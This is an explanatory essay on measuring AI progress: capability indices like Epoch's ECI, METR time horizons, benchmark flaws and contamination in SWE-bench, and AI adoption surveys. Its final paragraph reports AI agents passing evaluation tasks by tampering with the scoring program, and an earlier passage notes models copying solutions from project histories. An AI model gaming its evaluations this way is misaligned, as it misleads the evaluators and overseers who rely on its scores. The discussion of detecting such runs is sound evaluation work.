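# Weighing different measures of AI progress and anticipating what comes next

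## What counts as progress and why the measures disagree

Measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means comparing systems from different dates. Researchers compare their scores on test questions, the length of the jobs they can finish, their price, and the changes in the firms and laboratories that use them. These measures have no common unit, and they often support different conclusions about how far AI has come and how fast it is improving.

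Four well-known measures cover all or much of the year from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026. A capability index combines a system's scores on many tests into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its recent values appear in Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*. A time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the standard series, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The U.S. Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every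 two weeks* tabulates the answers. OpenAI has released data on the tasks its models complete inside the company, and Naam interprets the data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Measure | Readings | Pattern | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index (ECI) | 166 for GPT-6 Astra (released September 2026); 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Steady rise, then a score above the earlier trend | Jaeho Lee; Bogaart and colleagues |
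| Time horizon at 50% success | About 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025); about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Repeated doubling | Timothy Lee |
| Share of US firms using AI | 17.3% (mid-November 2025); 21.8% (late July 2026); 24.6% (early October 2026) | Gradual climb | Kent Applied |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks at 80% success | June to October 2026 only | Growth far slower than extended benchmark trends predicted | Naam |

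Adoption is a good measure of AI progress if "progress" means AI doing more in the economy, but a poor one if it means better AI systems, since more firms could adopt last year's models without any new model appearing. This disagreement mostly disappears once people specify what the number measures.

The conflict between time horizons and OpenAI's internal tasks is harder to resolve, because both measure ability by task length. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, whereas Naam describes the work inside OpenAI as far messier. His comparison covers only a few months, and he compares OpenAI's data with extrapolations and scenarios, so it tests forecasts more directly than it tests METR's measurements. Still, either ability on self-contained tasks carries over only partly to messier ones, or the two measures use different criteria for success.

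### What there is to measure

Suppose a company wants an AI system to repair faults in its software. Performance is the hardest repair the system can make. Breadth is the range of other work it can do, and reliability is how often it succeeds on repeated attempts at the same fault. The company will also want to know how much a repair costs, how long it takes, and how much human help it needs, including writing the instructions and checking the result. The last measure is the system's effects in the world, such as whether customers get better software or whether the company hires fewer programmers. A new model can improve on one of these measures and stay the same or get worse on another.

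Brundage emphasized this point in *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), when most AI systems were specialized. He preferred the plural "states of the art", because the best result on an average home computer and the best result on the world's largest cluster are useful for different purposes. He also argued that, other things being equal, a result represents more progress if a non-expert can obtain it than if a graduate student has to adapt the program. And he warned against adding up separate achievements, because having one program that handles language well and another that handles images well does not mean anyone can combine them to do a job that needs both.

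In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, tried to cover the whole field on one page. They sorted the literature into problems, metrics for each problem, and dated measurements on each metric, from chess and Atari games to speech recognition and school science exams. They did not combine the results into a single score. One problem, which they marked as unsolved, was to build a single system able to solve every other solved problem in the collection. The EFF has not updated the page since 2017, so it shows how progress was viewed when AI systems still lacked breadth.

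Test conditions also affect scores. Today's models usually work inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Measures disagree even more when they cover different stages of a model's training. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a mass of text, and most of OpenAI's gains in those years came from later training.

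### How a benchmark score arises and how it fails

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard test of programming ability. It contains 500 tasks, each based on a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, then tries to fix the problem by changing the code. Automated tests that the system has not seen check the result. Some of these tests failed on the original code and should now pass, while others passed and should still pass. The system fails the task if any test fails.

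A benchmark scored as a percentage separates systems well only in the middle of its range. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on subjects from history to genetics, random guessing earns 25%, so the 32.4% scored by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was close to the floor. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. That left little room for improvement, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which Timothy Lee estimates puts the realistic ceiling at around 93%. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Developers then move on to a harder test, and the old series of scores ends. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) notes that this makes progress hard to follow over long periods.

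The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an attempt to find out whether progress in AI programming had slowed or the benchmark could no longer measure it. The company took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were so narrow that they rejected working fixes; one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description does not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

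Those percentages refer only to the hard tasks. They come to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, so the highest score a model could legitimately get is probably near 84%. This estimate is rough because a lucky guess can pass a narrow test and the engineers did not audit the other 362 tasks. Still, it suggests that 80.9% is much closer to the maximum than it first appears, and that a score well above 84% would be suspicious.

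OpenAI already had evidence of contamination, which means that test questions or answers have entered the training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced a parameter the hidden tests required. To see how far the contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. The audit shows that the models had been exposed to the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

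OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test in the same style. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, and retracted its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). This time the faults could raise scores as well as lower them. The reviewers found overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions, but also tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

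A separate audit of the whole set, posted in the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. OpenAI's figures come closer to that range, at about 23% and 25%, when tasks whose main fault was a weak test are excluded. If roughly a quarter of the tasks really reject fair solutions, a score of 80.3% should be out of reach, so some models must have guessed what the tests required or found the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. The number of broken tasks did not change over the eight months, so faulty tests alone cannot explain a rise of 57 points. Models very probably did get better at programming, but the score can no longer show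 by how much.

### What the numbers permit

Even when a test is flawless, the arithmetic its scores support depends on their scale. Places in a race form an ordinal scale, so they show that the winner beat the runner-up but not whether by a second or a minute. Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. Running time is a ratio scale, with a true zero, so 40 minutes is twice as long as 20.

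The percentage of tasks solved is a ratio scale as a count of tasks, but as a measure of ability it is often no better than ordinal. The last ten points may require far more skill than the first ten, or none at all if the remaining tasks are faulty. The ECI is at best an interval scale, so it can make sense to say that one system leads another by 8 points, but not that it is 5% more capable.

Because hours have a true zero, a time horizon of 12 hours is four times as long as one of 3 hours in human time. It does not follow that the system is four times as able, or that each doubling is an equal achievement. Timothy Lee calculates that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, and he is right to put "harder" in quotation marks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming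 that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

### From the score to what people care about

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is named after. For AI, it helps to split the question into two inferences. The first is from the score to the thing tested, such as from a pass on SWE-bench to the conclusion that the system repaired the fault. Bad tests and contamination make this inference unreliable. The second is from the thing tested to what one wanted to know, such as whether AI can take over a programmer's job. This inference can fail even when every test item is sound.

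METR's latest work is mostly about the second step. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on abilities that matter for AI research, and the rest of its title adds that these are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks are weak evidence about judgement in general, but their results are consistent with the gap in the table between benchmark trends and work inside a laboratory.

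The adoption figures have problems at both steps, even though they don't come from testing AI systems. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), that wording left out simple tasks like drafting emails. The Bureau now asks about use in any business function. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison charted the share of firms with at least 250 employees that said yes, which rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Most of that jump probably came from the new wording, because the share then took eight months to rise from 30% to about 40%. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super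 Intelligence". The overall share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new name seems to have changed little.

Estimates of AI adoption also depend on who is surveyed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. These figures could all be correct, because the surveys differ in country, in question and in whether they weight firms by size.

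None of these percentages measures what AI does for a firm. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and those who used AI themselves used it for little more than an hour and a half a week. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) cites a Census survey in which about half of the AI-using businesses appeared not to use it for any specified task. The series is still of practical use because firms have predicted it rather well. In the winter they expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and by late July it stood at 21.8%. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similarly close match between plans and outcomes for the first half of 2025.

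People who accept all of these difficulties still hold five different views about what should count as progress. Some favor one general score, arguing that systems good at one test tend to be good at others, so a capability index removes most of the noise while keeping most of the information. Others measure by human working time because they want a unit that a layman can picture and that does not run out at 100%. A third group prefers a profile of separate abilities, and can cite GPT-6 Astra, which scored above Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI but below it in software engineering. A fourth says that a success means little without knowing its cost, how reliably it repeats and how much human help it took. The last group, which includes Naam, would judge progress by real work and thinks benchmarks give at most a hint of how systems perform there.

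## The case for one general score

AI systems from 2023 and 2026 have few tests in common. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The harder tests that replace them are little use for older systems, because nearly all of those systems would score close to zero. Even systems from the same month often have scores on different benchmarks, partly because developers choose which results to publish.

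Supporters of a general score argue that scores on different tests tend to rise together. A system that beats another at mathematics usually also beats it at programming and science questions. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's results on mental tests, and they call the shared component a general factor. If a general factor explains most of the differences in AI systems' scores, almost any test gives some evidence about it, and researchers can compare two systems that have never taken the same test.

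Combining the latest scores directly does not achieve this. Artificial Analysis publishes an index built from several current benchmarks and replaces them as they saturate. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber, describes how the firm issued three versions of the index within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's release. Astra's score went from 61 to 55 to 53, and Claude Fable 5.1's went from 66 to 57 to 53. Neither model had changed, but Fable's five-point lead disappeared because the firm had changed the mix of tests. A score from one version is therefore a poor guide to a score from another.

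The alternative, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who took different exams. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) explains that an ordinary average rests on classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and counts every question as equally informative. Item response theory instead assumes that each system has a hidden ability, and that the chance of a right answer depends on that ability and the question's difficulty. Two systems with the same percentage can then receive different ability estimates if the questions they missed differ in how well they separate strong systems from weak ones.

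### How two systems can share a scale without sharing a test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks rather than single questions, because question-by-question results are often unavailable. Their equation is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the ability of the AI system and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope, α, sets how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to ability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a system one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a system two units above should score 88%. The curve of score against ability is S-shaped, nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends.

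Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 1. Test E is easy, and its difficulty is set at 0. Test H is hard, and nobody knows its difficulty yet. Three systems have taken them:

| System | Score on E | Score on H | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking system | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| A | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
| B | Not tested | 50% | 3 |

The linking system scored 88% on E, so its ability is two units above E's difficulty, at 2. It scored 27% on H, so its ability is one unit below H's difficulty, which must be 3. System A scored 73% on E, so its ability is 1. System B scored 50% on H, so its ability equals H's difficulty, 3. B is therefore two units ahead of A, although its raw score is lower and they have no test in common.

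The estimates also yield testable predictions. B should score about 95% on the easy test, and A about 12% on the hard one. If A instead scored 60% on the hard test, the two tests would probably be measuring different things.

The example is weak because it relies on a single linking system. If that system had scored 12% on H instead of 27%, H would have difficulty 4 and B would have ability 4, while A would stay at 1. One unlucky result would have widened the gap between A and B by half. Real comparisons need many systems that have taken both easier and harder tests.

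They also need the slopes, which differ a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty on the ECI scale. A system has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates systems of similar ability more sharply, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ability. A rise of ten percentage points means a larger gain in ability on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI.

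### Fitting 1,324 scores at once

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete grid would have held. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, which did not always test every model in the same way. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They also left out systems with a harness built for one benchmark, because those would have looked more capable in general than they were.

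No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces that many real scores exactly, so the researchers used a least-squares fit. The computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It predicts each score, squares the error, and adjusts all the values until the sum of the squares is as small as possible. A mild penalty keeps the values from becoming extreme.

This procedure has no single answer unless some values are fixed in advance. Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the equation, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by assigning a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to one benchmark, WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. A score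 of 0 means only that a model's ability equals WinoGrande's difficulty.

On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise is not built into the method. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress at that rate.

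A long series on one scale also lets researchers estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ho and colleagues first measured how much ability rises with compute within families of models trained by the same recipe, then subtracted that effect from the growth in ability at the frontier. Better methods accounted for about 0.3 units a year, which means that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold each year. But only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, and their results varied so much that the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall each year.

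### What the general score predicts

A number can summarize benchmarks neatly and still be of little use for anything else. Ho and colleagues therefore compared their ability estimates with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both values, then used it to predict the rest. The R² was 0.85, which means that the line accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. (This is not the correlation coefficient r, with which people sometimes confuse it.)

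Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than using the average horizon for every model. One might have expected a programming benchmark to predict the horizons best, because METR measured them on software tasks.

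This is good evidence that combining benchmarks removes noise, but weaker evidence that the general score and the time horizon measure the same thing. Newer models did better on both, and any two quantities that grow over the same years will correlate to some extent. Also, only about two dozen models had both values, which left roughly ten for the check.

The link with time horizons expresses the yearly growth in a more familiar unit, but the paper gives two results. Its main text puts the horizon's doubling time at around 5 months, while a footnote that works through the arithmetic gives about 4. The footnote's figure follows from the fitted line, on which a year's growth of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. A doubling time of 5 months would need growth of only about 0.45 units a year, which is the bottom of the confidence interval.

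Another check is whether the general score predicts results on individual benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, and for those with more than 25 it was 0.71. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call these differences weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on work with images.

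Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored above their general level in software engineering, and this pattern has lasted. Their weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. Supporters of a general score can cite such findings, because a raw score of 70% in programming does not show whether a system is unusually good at programming or good at most things, and a general score supplies that comparison.

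To make these comparisons, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general calculation and re-estimates each model's ability from the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall performs on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 160 would.

### The ECI today

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation on a more convenient scale. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixes the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Those two models were 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. Growth of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year.

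Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors worked there. The index itself is an independent product, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI has also replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near the ends of a benchmark carry little information about ability. Epoch AI lists these values for some of the models that led when they came out:

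| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

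Claude Fable 5 is less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and both intervals are about six points wide, so we can't reliably tell from the index which is better. Claude Fable 5's 12.5-point lead over GPT-5 is far too large for noise of that size to explain. The two fixed models have no interval because every other model's uncertainty is measured relative to them.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without that ability was 6 points a year. If scores had kept rising by 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5, they would have reached about 166 in September 2026, which is what GPT-6 Astra scored, and about 168 in November, some 6 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174. The significance of such changes of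 pace depends on whether a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, as Epoch AI intends.

Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so new results can shift the score of a model that has not changed. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported an ECI of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's later table lists 161.6 and 162.5. Both figures for Opus 5 were correct when Epoch AI published them, but comparing one model's earlier score with another's later score would give the wrong gap, so comparisons should use values from the same edition.

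### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic calculates its own index, the AECI, using Epoch AI's method and adding the company's internal benchmarks. The AECI first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports Anthropic's tests of that model. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the company gave the results only as a graph, so outsiders had to read the values off it.

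The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* report that the AECI uses data from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. More benchmarks should make the estimates for Anthropic's own models steadier, and outside developers can hardly train for tests they have never seen. But, as with the linking system, few models have results on both the internal and the public tests, so AECI values are not comparable with public ECI values. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the calculation either.

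Anthropic uses the AECI mainly to watch for changes in how fast its own models improve. METR also used it in a November 2026 assessment of the company. According to Globaia, a website that summarized the assessment, METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The index can therefore give different rates of progress depending on which models it includes.

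### The assumptions behind the number

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe what an AI system can do. They assumed one dimension because it was the simplest version of the method and they wanted to see whether it worked at all. They also note that a principal components analysis, which looks for the few patterns that explain most of the variation in scores, found a second pattern in essentially the same data. The current record holder, Claude Fable 5.2, does not lead on every test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on a programming benchmark but lost by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of business workflows. A buyer who needs help with business workflows would be wrong to choose by the ECI alone. Highly specialized models can also get a low ECI while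 being excellent in their field.

The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate, because most systems at first score near zero, on the flat part of the curve. With a slope of 1, a system four units below a test's difficulty should score about 2%, and a system six units below should score about 0.2%. On a test of 50 questions, that is the difference between one right answer and none. Low scores therefore show that a test is very hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. The estimates should improve once some systems score near the middle of the range.

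Because the score treats each benchmark as a unit, it also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much. The original set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. A general score also has the faults of the benchmarks it combines, including broken tasks and contaminated answers. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which limits developers' ability to show only their best scores, but it cannot stop them from training for well-known benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the real gap between those models and the leading closed ones may be larger than the ECI suggests.

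Jo and Wilson raise a more basic objection. Item response theory treats the part of a score that ability does not explain as random error. This is fairly reasonable for people, but AI systems can do consistently better or worse when someone rephrases a question or changes the instructions around it. These errors need not cancel out with more scores. If every developer tests its own model with the wording that gives it the best results, the estimates can look precise and still be too high. The intervals in Epoch AI's table allow for some benchmarks being noisier than others, but they would not reveal a bias that affects all of one model's results.

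## The case for measuring by human working time

Most people can roughly understand what changed if AI systems could do half-hour programming tasks last year and can do day-long ones now, whereas a rise of 14 points a year on the ECI means little to anyone who does not know the scale. Evaluators can also add longer tasks when systems master the existing ones, so the same chart can cover both GPT-2, which could do tasks that take people a few seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6.

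A familiar unit also lets people say in advance what level of AI capability would worry them. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an online essay critical of the measure, METR suggested that AI might automate much of AI research at a horizon of tens of hours, and might be able to do catastrophic harm to society at a horizon of one month. These thresholds are guesses, but there is no natural way to express them as a percentage on a benchmark.

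The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says that Wall Street investors as well as AI researchers are obsessed with METR's chart. The chart is easy to misread. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the AI system spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. METR wants tasks that can't be split up this way, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault.

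### From a stopwatch to a horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For two people who took 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

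Each model then attempts every task six times inside a harness, which METR first adjusts on a small separate set of tasks. Programs score the results, and METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. If a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people instead of on AI systems' scores.

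Suppose a model gets these results:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 27% |

These rates lie on a curve with β = 0.5 and a 50% horizon of 4 hours. Real results don't fall exactly on a curve, so a computer finds the best-fitting one. The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Since σ(1.39) is 80% and β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is 2.77 doublings shorter than 4 hours, or about 35 minutes.

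### Why 50% and 80% give such different answers

The 80% horizon in this example is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the gap depends entirely on the slope. If success fell twice as fast with length (β = 1), the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours but the 80% horizon would be 92 minutes. Real curves can be flatter than the example's. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was a record at the time, while the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so whether Opus 4.5 was a big advance depended on the success rate used.

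The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, since unreliability is the main problem with generative AI. This is a fair criticism of how people use the chart, but a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes the model's estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure therefore came from differences between tasks that take people about equally long. Users can rely on GPT-5 far more than "50%" suggests if they can recognise the tasks it always solves, but otherwise they have to check everything.

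Marcus also points out that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success. METR has practical reasons for not measuring these. In the example above, the 99% horizon would be about 25 seconds, so METR would need a great many very short tasks, and if even 2% of them were faulty, no model could reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are much alike. Even if that is correct, a 99% horizon could double as often as the 50% horizon and still be hundreds of times shorter.

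### From the first chart to the limits of the suite

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They used 170 tasks: 66 that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 from a set called HCAST that take about a minute to 30 hours, and 7 machine learning research tasks that take at least 8 hours. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity.

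METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), or TH1.1, added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, because some of the others were no longer available, needed a very different harness, or had never been near the frontier. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole series but only 89 days for models since 2024.

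In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the penalty on extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 89-day doubling time predates the correction, so it is probably too short. Later estimates are closer to four months, and the doubling time reported with METR's November 2026 update is 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January data, had already estimated growth of about tenfold a year.

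By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and others that it mostly fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors 8 hours or less. A METR staff member's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, counts only 19 software tasks longer than that. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein, quoted by Timothy Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

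An example shows why the upper end of the interval is so high. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours, and a model solves 80% of the 4-hour tasks and 60% of the 16-hour tasks. Extending the curve gives a 50% horizon of about 28 hours. If the model solved 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, its horizon would be about 141 hours. If the suite had only ten 16-hour tasks, solving one more of them would therefore multiply the horizon by about five.

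In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Some commentators concluded that Mythos had broken the chart. Marcus correctly replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room at 80%. Naam puts Mythos's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, a length at which METR has many more tasks.

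Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. An AI agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people review the suspicious ones and change scores where necessary. The right score for a cheating run is not obvious. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly, and leaving it out changes the mix of tasks.

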